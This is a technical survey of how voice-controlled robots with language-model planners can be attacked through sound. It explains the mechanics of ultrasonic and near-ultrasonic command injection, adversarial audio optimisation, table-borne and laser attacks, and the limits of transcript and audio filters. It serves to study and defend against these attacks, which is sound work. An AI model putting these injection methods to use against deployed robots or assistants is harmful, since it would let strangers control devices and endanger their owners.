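# Spoken-Command Attacks on Voice-Controlled Robots Through Speech Recognition

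## How a spoken command reaches a robot's planner

In a voice-controlled robot, a microphone records what a person says, software called a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a controller turns the transcript into movement. Early voice-controlled robots responded to a short list of fixed phrases. Many current ones pass the transcript to a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text. The model acts as the robot's planner by working out what the speaker wants and choosing a sequence of actions to achieve it.

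A spoken-command attack uses sound to make a voice-controlled robot do something its owner did not ask for, or to stop it from doing something the owner did ask for. The attacker may speak the command aloud, hide it in music or noise, or send it as a signal that people can't hear. Speech recognisers also get words wrong when there is no attack, and the robot then acts on an order that nobody gave. If a robot has a safety check on its commands, the check often uses only the transcript, so it can be no more reliable than the transcript.

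### From sound to movement

Suppose a two-armed robot has a glass in its left hand and its owner says "do not open the left gripper".

A spoken command reaches the microphone as pressure changes in the air. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) describes the small silicon microphones that most voice-controlled devices use. In these, the pressure flexes a thin membrane beside a fixed plate, and the changing gap produces an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing, and a digitiser samples what is left, typically 44,100 times a second. Inaudible commands can still get through because the microphone and amplifier distort the signal slightly, which can turn ultrasound into ordinary speech frequencies before it reaches the filter.

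Next, a voice activity detector separates speech from silence and background noise. The simplest detectors go by loudness. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference manual for the company's live speech interface, also describes one that estimates from the meaning of the words whether the speaker has finished. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because they happen before the speech is transcribed. For example, a detector that starts a moment late can cut "do not" from the start of a command.

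Many systems also wait for a wake word. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2017 Amazon's Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it clearly and loudly, while Apple's Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. After activation, such systems typically switched to recognition that works for any speaker, so someone else could give the command even if the wake word was tied to one voice.

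The recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, which goes to the planner. *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in a Toyota household robot that a team from two Japanese universities prepared for the RoboCup@Home competition. The robot runs a voice activity detector and then Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Its planner receives the transcript together with a description of the robot's role, information about the surroundings and a list of 12 skills, which are ready-made routines such as moving to a place, finding an object or grasping it. For "Bring me the cup on the desk", the planner chains the skills for moving, finding and grasping, and these routines control the cameras and motors. For the gripper command, the correct plan does not open the left hand.

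Some planners write program code instead of picking from a list. *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) describes an industrial robot of this type whose user hesitated over a distance, saying "Two... twenty centimeters to the left." Whisper ran the numbers together as "twotwenty", but the planner still wrote code for the correct move of 0.2 metres. This tolerance is useful, but it also means that a damaged transcript may produce a plan instead of an error message.

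### What one wrong word does

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is word error rate. Compare the transcript with what the person said, count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

"Do not open the left gripper" has six words. If the recogniser transcribes "gripper" as "grippers", that is one substitution, so the word error rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. Leaving out "not" is one deletion and gives the same rate. The plural would probably make no difference to the robot, but the missing "not" makes it open the gripper and drop the glass it is holding.

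Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how much the effect of a transcription error depends on the kind of word it changes. They took 210 requests to voice-operated software and made a single edit to each transcript, varying the kind of word while keeping the number and type of edits equal. They then checked whether a language model still produced the right software call. Edits to function words such as "the" lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 21.9 for numbers and 25.7 for negations. A second language model gave nearly the same ordering, with drops of 3.3 points for function words and 23.3 for negations. The models were small (seven and eight billion parameters) and the actions were software calls, not robot movements, so the exact figures may not carry over. However, a stronger planner would not obviously help if the recognizer dropped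 "not" from "Do not open the left gripper", because the remaining words still form a grammatical English sentence with no sign that one is missing.

### Designs with and without a transcript

The household robot is a cascaded system, in which a separate recogniser turns speech into text and a language model then works from that text. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Voice Agents*, their survey of such systems, that cascades make errors easier to locate because an engineer can inspect what passed between the stages. However, cascades add delay and lose whatever plain text leaves out, such as tone of voice and people talking over one another. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design where each stage must be visible, for example to run policy checks on the text before the language model responds.

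An audio-native model processes sound directly and doesn't need a transcript. This design reached robot planning as a commercial product in July 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can stream audio, video or text straight into the model and give it navigation software or a movement-generating model to use as tools. Google's *Robotics with streaming* explains that the model replies with a tool call, and the robot's own software executes the call and sends back the result.

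*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) sends raw audio to the language model behind a wheelchair-mounted arm to avoid the mistakes a separate recogniser makes on short commands. Without a transcript, however, a text-based safety check has nothing to inspect. A developer can restore the transcript by running a recogniser alongside the model, an option OpenAI's live speech interface offers, but the model does not use that transcript. OpenAI warns that the text may diverge from the model's own interpretation and calls it "a rough guide". The two processes also run independently, so the text can arrive after the model has begun to respond. A safety check on the text may therefore approve "do not open the left gripper" while the model acts on something else, or may reject a command that the robot is already carrying out.

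### Where a filter can sit

An audio filter examines the recording, so it fits either design, because both begin with one. It can look for traces of manipulation, perform speaker verification (checking whether the voice belongs to an enrolled person), or perform liveness detection (checking whether the sound came from a live human speaker and not from a loudspeaker or an injected signal). These checks do not assess what the command would do. Xu and colleagues also stress that even a correctly identified speaker may lack the authority for a particular operation.

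A transcript filter checks the text of a command before the planner receives it. The simplest version is a fixed list of allowed commands. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a puzzle-building robot arm that accepts three Korean commands, for start, stop and retry. The software acts only if the recogniser's confidence exceeds 0.9 and the transcript lies within two edits of a listed command. Such a list blocks nearly everything an attacker might say, but it also blocks nearly all the commands an owner might want to give, which defeats the purpose of using a language model as the planner. A filter for open-ended commands has to evaluate their meaning from the text alone.

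Steinberg and Gal (2026) point out in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that a warning shouted by a person and the same warning played by a hidden loudspeaker produce identical transcripts, so the text doesn't show where the words came from. They distinguish three ways of wiring a robot's inputs. The owner's orders and all other nearby speech can share one stream of text. An earlier stage can label each utterance as coming from a verified or unknown speaker. Or the owner can give orders through a separate trusted channel, such as typing, so that only background speech arrives as audio. These speaker labels have to come from the sound or from another sensor, such as a camera, because no later stage can recover them from the text.

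A command can be checked one last time after planning, just before the robot moves. Xiao and Cossovich designed their robot arm around this check. Their language model turns each request into a structured form naming the target, the destination and the routine to run. Fixed rules then check the form without using a language model. The form must be valid, the target and destination must be present and unambiguous, and the routine must be trained and permitted. The arm must also be ready, with the target visible and speed and reach within limits. If the form is incomplete, the system asks the user a question; if any other check fails, the arm does not move. A separate detector on the device recognizes "stop" and halts the arm without using the language model. In tests, the system handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly and halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds.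 One of the two researchers spoke all 60 utterances, and nobody tried to deceive the system.

None of the five rules checks who gave the command. They also wouldn't keep the robot from dropping the glass if speech recognition missed the word "not". The resulting plan would be to open the left gripper, which passes the rules because it is a valid action on an existing part at a normal speed. Rejecting it would require a rule that also checks what the gripper is holding.

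In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) propose using evidence from the audio when checking the plan. In their analysis, acting is right only if the speech was meant for the machine, the speaker had the authority to ask, and the words are correct. The probability that all three hold cannot exceed that of the least likely one, so a confident transcript is never enough by itself. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the joint probability is about 0.86.

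Whether a probability of 0.86 is high enough depends on the action. Let G be the benefit of a correct action, C the harm from a wrong one, and κ the burden of asking the user a question. If asking always resolves the doubt, the robot should act without asking only when the probability that the action is correct is at least 1 − κ/(G + C). Latif and colleagues set G to 1 and κ to 0.3 for illustration. If C is 1, the threshold is 0.85 and the robot may act. If C is 10 because nobody can undo the mistake, the threshold is 0.97 and the robot should ask. The real values are seldom known this precisely, but the formula shows why the same confidence in a transcript might justify turning on a lamp but not opening a hand that holds a glass.

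### Four cases, and what the attacker controls

The failures in this subject differ in what people nearby would notice and in whether anyone has to cause them.

| Case | Do bystanders hear the command? | Does the transcript match what people heard? | Is an attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised person speaking plainly | Yes | Yes | No; a guest or a television is enough |
| Adversarial audio: sound altered by computation so that a model registers words that people do not hear | No; they hear music, noise or other words | No | Yes |
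| Inaudible command: ultrasound, light or another signal that a microphone registers as speech | No; they hear nothing | No; text appears where people heard silence | Yes |
| Misrecognition: a wrong transcript that no attacker caused | They hear the real command | No | No |

The transcript column assumes a cascaded system. In three of the four cases, a person who compared the transcript with what was audible in the room would find a mismatch, but a transcript filter cannot make that comparison. In the fourth case, plain speech by an unauthorised person, the transcript matches what was said, so even a perfect recogniser would not prevent the attack.

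*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on robots by the first point at which the attacker makes the system's data untrustworthy. Under this scheme, a stranger's plain order enters as an instruction, while adversarial audio and inaudible commands enter earlier, in the raw sensor signal. A filter that looks for manipulated audio may therefore detect the signal attacks, but it won't detect a stranger speaking in an ordinary voice. To guard against that, the robot needs speaker verification or some other evidence of who is talking.

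Throughout, the attacker controls nearby sound (or, for some inaudible commands, another signal aimed at the microphone) but not the robot's software. Zhang and colleagues described a version of this assumption in 2017. Their attacker cannot touch the device, change its settings, install anything on it or get the owner to press a button, but can study another unit of the same model beforehand and can leave a loudspeaker near the target or carry one past it. Steinberg and Gal let the attacker control the sound around the robot but not change its camera images, its task or the developer's standing instructions to the language model. They also consider a break-in at a cloud transcription service, which could affect a whole fleet at once. This would be a software intrusion, which securing the microphone would not prevent.

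Attackers who control only sound can differ greatly in what they know about the recogniser. Speaking a command in an ordinary voice requires no such knowledge, while computing adversarial audio works best with access to the model's internals. An attacker can get that access for the Japanese household robot because it uses Whisper, which OpenAI has published for anyone to download and study.

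## What theory says about hidden commands and text filters

A published recogniser is no help to an attacker who sends ultrasound, because the microphone itself turns the ultrasonic command into speech.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A perfect microphone would produce a signal exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones come close for audible sound, but strong ultrasound brings out a small extra term that grows with the square of the pressure. If x is the incoming sound and y is the signal leaving the amplifier, then

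y = a₁x + a₂x²

where a₁ is the ordinary gain and a₂ is much smaller. Higher powers of x exist too, but they are usually weak enough to ignore.

Squaring creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) gives the example of two tones at 25 and 30 kHz, both inaudible to people, that make the microphone record a tone at the difference, 5 kHz, which is well within human hearing.

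A voice contains many frequencies at once, so an attacker uses amplitude modulation, the method behind AM radio. The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the voice signal m(t). For a carrier of frequency f, the sound is

x(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Since cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), the squared term becomes

a₂x² = (a₂/2)(1 + m)² + (a₂/2)(1 + m)² · cos(4πft)

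The part with the cosine lies around twice the carrier frequency, and the ordinary term a₁x lies around the carrier itself. Both are far above 20 kHz, so the microphone's low-pass filter removes them and leaves

(a₂/2)(1 + m)² = a₂/2 + a₂m + (a₂/2)m²

The constant a₂/2 carries no sound. The term a₂m is the attacker's command, now an ordinary speech signal. The m² term is distortion that normal speech would hardly produce, so a detector can look for it. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) derive the same expression in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (a different paper from Song and Mittal's) and use it to build a detector.

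Modulating a 40 kHz carrier with a 400 Hz tone produces three ultrasonic tones, at 39.6, 40 and 40.4 kHz. Two pairs of these tones are 400 Hz apart and one pair is 800 Hz apart, so squaring the signal produces tones at 400 Hz and 800 Hz. The formula gives the same two frequencies. With m = cos(2π·400t), m² equals ½ + ½cos(2π·800t), so the microphone records the 400 Hz tone with strength a₂ and an 800 Hz tone a quarter as strong. Squaring also produces tones at the sums of the ultrasonic frequencies, between 79.2 and 80.8 kHz, which the filter removes.

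Real hardware doesn't follow the simple formula exactly. Zhang and colleagues sent a 400 Hz tone to a Nexus 7 tablet on a range of carrier frequencies and measured tones at 400, 800 and 1,200 Hz. The squared term can't produce 1,200 Hz from this signal, but a fourth-power term or a second round of distortion further along the circuit could. At some carrier frequencies the unwanted tones were stronger than the 400 Hz tone, which the formula also rules out, and speech recognition failed on commands sent at those frequencies. The formula explains why the attack is possible, but researchers need measurements to find out which devices are vulnerable and from how far away.

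Because a₂ is small, the attacker needs strong ultrasound, which also causes squaring in the attacker's own loudspeaker and makes it play the command out loud. Roy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the frequencies of the voice among many small speakers, so that their combined leakage stayed below the threshold of hearing.

An attacker could also use the effect to drown out speech. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a bracelet to protect its wearer from eavesdropping. It modulates noise onto ultrasound, so that the noise appears inside nearby microphones and covers speech. The same signal might keep a robot from registering the word "stop".

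### Why a digital filter comes too late

The squaring happens in the microphone's membrane and amplifier, before the signal reaches the low-pass filter, so the filter lets the command through and removes only the ultrasound, which was the clearest sign of an attack.

A digital filter placed after the microphone therefore has no ultrasound left to remove. It could block the speech frequencies, but that would block the owner's commands too. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) describes this as a general weakness of sensors. Cryptography can protect a measurement once it is digital, but nothing can authenticate the earlier conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal.

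Hardware changes can act earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest microphones that do not respond to ultrasound, or a circuit, placed before the low-pass filter, that detects a modulated command and subtracts it. Roy and colleagues point out that a second microphone that records ultrasound would be enough to reveal the attack. A robot already in someone's home has none of this hardware, so its software has to work with the m² term.

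The m² term produces a recognisable pattern when the signal is speech. A voice consists of a narrow band of frequencies around the speaker's pitch and further bands at multiples of it. Squaring mixes each band with itself, which produces energy below 50 Hz, where human voices have almost none. Roy and colleagues first tried measuring the energy in that range, but fans, air conditioners and wind also produce it, and a quiet attack signal produces little of it. They then checked whether the low-frequency energy rose and fell in step with the energy around the speaker's pitch. They also used the waveform's asymmetry, which arises because m² is never negative.

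An attacker who knows about the detector could try to cancel the trace by playing −m² as ordinary low-frequency sound. But that sound and the ultrasound reach the microphone differently, so the attacker would have to predict both paths very precisely. Covering the trace with noise is easier, but it raises the energy below 50 Hz, which is itself suspicious. This argument is good but, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, not a proof.

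Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *EarArray*, think a skilled attacker could remove such traces, and they look for a different clue. Ultrasound fades faster than speech as it travels and bends less easily around objects, so its level differs more between microphones on different sides of a device. Roy and colleagues had tried a related idea, comparing microphones about seven centimetres apart, but defeated it themselves by aiming two synchronised ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite directions. A better arrangement of microphones might withstand this attack, but their result shows that this clue isn't guaranteed to work either.

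### How an attacker computes adversarial audio

Adversarial audio exploits the recogniser instead of the microphone. The attacker starts with a recording x, such as a piece of music, and looks for a change δ that makes the recogniser f output a chosen text t. The problem is to

minimise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c · D(δ, x)

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that shrinks as the recogniser's output approaches the target text. D measures how noticeable the change is to a listener, and c sets the balance between the two aims.

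*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) solved a version of this problem for whole sentences. A neural-network recogniser is a long chain of smooth calculations, so an attacker who has the network can work out how raising or lowering each point of the waveform would affect the loss. The attacker shifts every point slightly in the helpful direction and repeats the process until the recogniser outputs the target text. Training a network works in much the same way, except that the network changes and the recordings stay fixed.

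Carlini and Wagner's changes were on average 31 decibels quieter than the original sound, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking in it. They could alter either speech or classical music. They could also make the recogniser transcribe nothing while a person was speaking, which took a smaller change than making it produce a phrase. For a robot, a missed "stop" could be as dangerous as an added command.

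Carlini and Wagner also showed that a short sound can hold more text than anyone could say in the same time. DeepSpeech, the recogniser they attacked, divides a recording into 50 slices per second and estimates which character belongs to each. In normal speech, many slices repeat a character or contain none, and the recogniser merges them into words. Carlini and Wagner could make almost every slice produce a new character. At that rate, "open the left gripper" takes less than half a second.

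Loudness is only a rough guide to what people notice, since a faint hiss is obvious in a pause but inaudible during a drum beat. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes the limits of hearing that an attacker can use. Each frequency has a threshold below which people hear nothing, even in a silent room. A loud tone raises that threshold for nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. A loud sound also hides quieter ones at the same frequency for a few hundred milliseconds afterwards, which is called temporal masking.

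In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) built frequency masking into D. For each short stretch of the original recording, they calculated how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before people would hear it. D counts only the part of the change above that threshold, so the change can be fairly strong wherever the original recording is loud enough to cover it.

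### Why an attack that works on a file can fail in a room

Carlini and Wagner gave their files directly to the recogniser. When they played the same files through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone, the attack stopped working. Random noise could also break it, even when the noise was too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech.

A sound crossing a room gets weaker, reflects off surfaces so that it arrives by several paths, and mixes with background noise (*Whispering Under the Eaves*, 2025). The microphone therefore records a blend of delayed copies of x + δ, but the attacker solved the problem for x + δ alone. Ordinary speech survives this because its features are large, whereas the attacker's change is tiny and depends on exact detail. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), timing errors of less than a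 millisecond can spoil such a change, while replayed or synthetic speech usually survives playback much better.

Attackers can prepare for this by minimising the average loss over many rooms:

minimise over δ: average over r of ℓ(f(r ∗ (x + δ)), t), while keeping δ small

Here r is a room response, which describes the echoes between one loudspeaker position and one microphone position. The sound after those echoes is r ∗ (x + δ). The attacker does not need to know the actual room, only what kind of room it is likely to be. *Whispering Under the Eaves* uses this method with 615 recorded room responses, although its purpose is to protect people's conversations from unwanted transcription.

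Qin and colleagues found that a change to the audio must be louder to work in more rooms, which makes it easier to hear. They tested this only in simulated rooms. Of the earlier attacks they review that did work through the air, one succeeded mainly with phrases of two or three words and another altered the music considerably. *ClearMask* (2025) still describes reverberation as a frequent reason such attacks fail outside the computer. A hidden command that works in any room without being noticed is therefore much harder to produce than the near-perfect results on files suggest.

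### What the attacker knows about the recogniser

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate directly how to change the sound. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and read the results, or can't test the target at all.

Keeping a recogniser secret gives less protection than one might expect. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that an attacker can build an approximate copy of a black-box system and run a white-box attack on the copy. An attacker can also use a public recogniser instead. Both approaches depend on transfer, meaning audio computed for one recogniser also fools another.

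In *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial audio computed in this way almost never transferred, even between two recognisers with the same design, training data and initial random seeds. However, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reported that such transfer was feasible. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that never queries the target. It computes the change against several different recognisers at once, so that it relies less on the quirks of any one of them.

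The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed only one public model, the small version of Whisper. The researchers changed a more abstract representation of the speech sounds, rather than the waveform itself, and then turned it back into audio. This audio raised the word error rate of the large version of Whisper to about 53%, and that of two recognisers with a different design to about 40%.

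This attack is untargeted, meaning that it makes the transcript wrong but the attacker does not choose which wrong words appear. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an attacker. A small error can matter more with a robot, which may do the opposite of what its owner wants if the transcript loses a "not". But the attacker could not count on losing that particular word, so an untargeted attack is better suited to making a robot unusable than to controlling it.

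### What a transcript cannot contain

However an attacker gets a command into the transcript, a transcript filter faces the same problem. The source of a sound (who or what produced it, and how) affects the audio, and the recogniser computes the transcript from the audio:

source → audio → transcript

Anyone who has the audio can produce the transcript and run any test that a transcript filter runs. The reverse is not possible, because many different recordings lead to the same text. The transcript therefore can't contain more information about the source than the audio does. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

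I(source; transcript) ≤ I(source; audio)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other.

If an intruder and the operator produce the same text, a transcript filter has to treat both alike. Replacing the filter with a more capable language model does not help, because the text does not contain the difference. Roy and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered removing the distortion from a suspicious recording and checking whether the text changed. They realised that it never would, because a recogniser that can transcribe the distorted command can also transcribe a cleaner version of it.

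Text can still provide statistical evidence, because intruders may ask for different things than owners do. Suppose that one order in 1,000 comes from an intruder, and that an intruder's order is 50 times as likely as an owner's to be "unlock the front door". The chance that this order came from an intruder is still only about 5%, so a filter that blocked it would stop about 20 genuine orders for each one from an intruder. If an intruder instead picks an order the owner gives every day, the text provides no statistical evidence.

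What each kind of filter can catch depends on who gave the order and what the text says:

| | The text is openly harmful ("throw the glass at him") | The text looks harmless ("open the left gripper") |
|---|---|---|
| The authorised operator gave the order | A transcript filter can catch it; an audio filter can't, because the voice and the recording are genuine | Neither filter has a reason to object |
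| Someone else gave the order | Either filter can catch it | Only an audio filter can catch it |

The lower right cell shows the main weakness of transcript filters. An attacker can make the robot drop a glass with the command "open the left gripper", which is a normal thing to say to a robot and doesn't mention the glass. The upper left cell shows the main weakness of audio filters, which have no basis for rejecting a dangerous request from the right person. A robot that has to handle both cases needs both filters, but using both causes more false alarms. If each filter independently and wrongly blocks 2% of genuine orders, together they block about 4%.

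In the table, the strongest claim for the audio filter is that it "can catch" attacks. A filter that looks for manipulation will pass a stranger who speaks normally, and a voice check may pass a recording of the owner. Eisenhofer and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker can always play the command openly. No recogniser can reject every such sound without also rejecting some legitimate speech. Their defence removes the sounds people can't hear from a recording before the recogniser processes it, so attacks are still possible but have to be audible.

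The upper right cell also covers a transcript from which speech recognition has dropped the word "not". Both filters let the order through because the speaker is authorised, the recording is genuine and the remaining words look harmless.

### What can restore some of the information

The inequality applies to a filter that has only the words. Many robots could give a filter more than that.

Context is the most useful addition to the filter because it doesn't come through the microphone. A camera may show that the room is empty, or the robot's records may show that its left hand is holding a glass. An attacker who controls only sound can't change either fact. However, context often shows only whether an order is plausible, not who gave it, so an attacker can wait until opening the gripper would make sense.

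Timing can also help, because many recognisers can report when each word began and ended. If "open the left gripper" took less than half a second, no person said it. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the command over a normal length of time, so the check catches only careless or very dense attacks. A robot can make timing more useful by asking an unpredictable question before a risky action. A recording prepared in advance can't answer it, although an attacker who can listen and respond still might.

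Plain text also leaves out the recogniser's confidence. Abdullah and colleagues explain that a recogniser estimates the probability of each character in each short slice of sound, then searches for a likely sequence. Several transcripts may fit the same recording, and the search does not always find the best one. If the filter also received the second-ranked transcript, it could detect that "do not open the left gripper" was almost as likely as "open the left gripper", and the robot could ask which one the operator meant.

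Confidence scores are less useful against a deliberate attack. Carlini and Wagner's quietest changes make each correct character score only slightly higher than the alternatives, so the recogniser's confidence is probably low. However, they also computed high-confidence versions that survived added noise, though these changes were about 10 decibels louder. An ultrasonic command can reach the recogniser as nearly clean speech, so a low score is unlikely. A stranger who speaks clearly will score as well as the owner.

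## Laboratory attacks on voice assistants and speech recognisers

Most experiments on these attacks have used phones and smart speakers. To carry out a spoken command, such a device has to wake up, transcribe the words correctly and perform the action. Researchers differ in which of these steps they count as a success, and in whether they play the sound in a room or give the recogniser a digital file. A 90% success rate may therefore mean that a lock opened in nine out of ten attempts, or only that a program transcribed nine out of ten files as the attacker wanted.

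### Ultrasound through the air

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues tested inaudible commands on 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car, which used seven speech recognisers between them. They placed each device in front of an ultrasonic loudspeaker in a laboratory with about 55 dB of background noise, typical of an office. They tested wake words and commands separately, waking the device by hand before each command, and counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched every word. Such an attacker needs to know the model of the device, because microphones differ in which ultrasonic frequencies they convert best, but need not know anything about the recogniser.

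Every model except the iPhone 6 Plus transcribed a full command correctly at some distance. The maximum ranges of 1.75 m for an iPhone 4s and 1.65 m for an Amazon Echo were exceptional. The paper gives a maximum for 17 combinations of device and recogniser, and nine of these are 30 cm or less. An Audi's voice control responded from up to 10 cm and an iPhone 6s from up to 4 cm. A smartphone transmitter, which would suit an attacker walking past, reached an Apple Watch from 2 cm, or from 27 cm with a small amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker attached.

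Noise affected whole commands more than wake words. With café noise played at 65 to 75 dB, an Apple Watch woke every time and transcribed a four-word command correctly in 80% of attempts. With street noise at 75 to 85 dB, it woke in 90% of attempts but transcribed the command correctly in only 30%. The language mattered much less. Three phrases in each of five languages, repeated ten times from 20 cm away, succeeded in 96% to 100% of attempts on average.

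Speaker verification on the wake word gave partial protection. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Of these, 35 (39%) woke the phone, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake.

Song and Mittal, also in 2017, tested fewer devices but repeated each attack more times. In a closed meeting room of about 6.5 by 4 metres, they sent one command 50 times to each of two devices. The attack succeeded all 50 times on an Android phone 3 m away and 40 times on an Amazon Echo 2 m away. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic covering its microphone.

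Raising the loudspeaker's input power about 2.6 times increased the range from 2.2 to 3.5 m for the phone and from 1.5 to 2.4 m for the Echo. On these figures, doubling the distance would take roughly four times the power. More power also increases the audible leakage, and Roy and colleagues report that Song and Mittal's attack was already partly audible at about 3 m.

Roy and colleagues built their divided-frequency system with 61 small loudspeakers to break this link between range and audibility. They sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to an iPhone and a Samsung phone, in a laboratory and an open corridor, while other loudspeakers played a selection of 130 background noises. They assumed the attacker already had a synthetic copy of the owner's voice for the phones' wake words. The leakage stayed 5 to 10 dB below the threshold of hearing, but the same command leaked sound almost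 5 dB above it when they did not divide the frequencies.

The abstract of Roy and colleagues' paper gives the range as 25 feet (7.6 m). However, the wake word worked half the time at an average distance of 24 feet (7.3 m), and complete commands had a slightly shorter range. The attack failed when doors and windows were closed, so an attacker outside a house would need an open one. Roy and colleagues think stronger amplifiers might overcome this, but they did not test any, and they were unsure whether such strong ultrasound would become audible in some other way.

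All these attacks insert a new command, which works best while nobody is talking. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* demonstrates a variant that works while the owner is speaking. Its ultrasound carries a computed disturbance instead of a spoken command, which makes the recogniser transcribe different words from the ones the owner said, or none at all.

### Ultrasound through a table

Obstacles weaken airborne ultrasound. An attacker can avoid them by fixing a small vibrating transmitter to the underside of a table, so that the ultrasound travels through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. Different frequencies travel through solid materials at different speeds, which smears the command. SurfingAttack, an earlier attack of this kind, did not correct for the smearing. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrected for it in advance and compared the two attacks on six phones (an iPhone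 12 and 13, a Samsung Galaxy S6 and S24, a Huawei Mate X6 and a Google Pixel 3).

Their attack had a median success rate above 89.8% for waking the phones' assistants and above 82.8% for making them carry out commands such as turning on the camera. SurfingAttack's median for waking the assistants was no higher than 74%. Both attacks succeeded every time at distances up to 55 cm, and the correction made more difference beyond that. On a wooden table, the new attack's success rate fell to 50% at 158 cm and SurfingAttack's at 110 cm. On fibreboard, they fell to 50% at 113 cm and 45 cm respectively.

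Table thickness had a large effect. Even at the higher of the two power levels tested, the new attack's success rate fell from 84% on a 10 mm wooden board to about 33% on a 20 mm one. Noise had a smaller effect. When the researchers sent 100 commands to an iPhone 13 from 50 cm away at each of several noise levels, the success rate fell from 100% at the quietest to 82% at the loudest.

This attack requires much more preparation than playing ultrasound across a room. The attacker needs about five seconds of the owner's speech to clone the voice, and microphones at the table to locate the phone. The system must also be trained on how different materials change sound. Liu and colleagues trained it on the same table materials used in their tests, so their results do not show how well it would work on a table made of another material.

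The weakness that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017 was still present in some phones released in 2024. The microphones of the Galaxy S24 and the Mate X6 turned ultrasound into commands that the phones' voice assistants carried out.

### Near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers

The attacks described so far need a special transmitter near the target. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, by Xia, Chen and Xu, instead uses frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play and most people hear poorly. A website, app or video can play the command through the victim's own equipment, so the attacker can be anywhere. Despite the paper's title, these sounds are more likely to be heard than ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear those frequencies.

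Xia and colleagues tested 17 devices, including phones, laptops and smart speakers. Commands played through a second device's loudspeaker worked on 16 of them, and commands played through the target's own loudspeaker worked on 10. The second method is harder because an assistant mutes or turns down its loudspeaker soon after it registers the wake word, in some cases after only 0.77 seconds. The rest of the command has to play before then, which in English left enough time for an order to call a five-digit number but not a full-length phone number.

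In some of these tests, the device acted on the command. An iPhone XR carried out a command to open a door after playing the sound itself, and an LG phone opened a smart lock when a web page on a nearby iMac played the sound. In both cases the researchers attacked their own devices. Their standard conditions favoured the attacker. When one device played the sound to another, the two lay 25 cm apart on a desk, with only 30 dB of background noise. The paper reports a maximum range of 4.6 m.

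The iPhone 6 Plus again resisted every attempt. Xia and colleagues compared its microphone with that of an iPhone X by playing both a high-pitched tone at increasing volume. The iPhone X began to distort the tone at 73 dB, and the 6 Plus at 115 dB. The 6 Plus's amplifier strengthens the signal less, so the distortion that the attack depends on appears only when the sound is extremely loud. This also explains why Zhang and colleagues could wake the same model only from 2 cm away.

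The weaker amplifier also made the phone worse at recognising quiet speech. When the researchers played a normal command at the volume of soft speech from 50 cm away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke in 10% of attempts and never recognised the whole command. The iPhone X and XR succeeded every time. A robot with a microphone like the 6 Plus's would be harder to attack with ultrasound, but its owner might have to raise their voice to stop it.

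### Laser light

A microphone can respond to light as well as sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied its brightness in step with a voice recording. The microphone produced an electrical signal that matched the recording. When they opened one microphone and lit its parts separately, they found that the light affected both the electronic chip and the membrane, and that it probably made the membrane vibrate.

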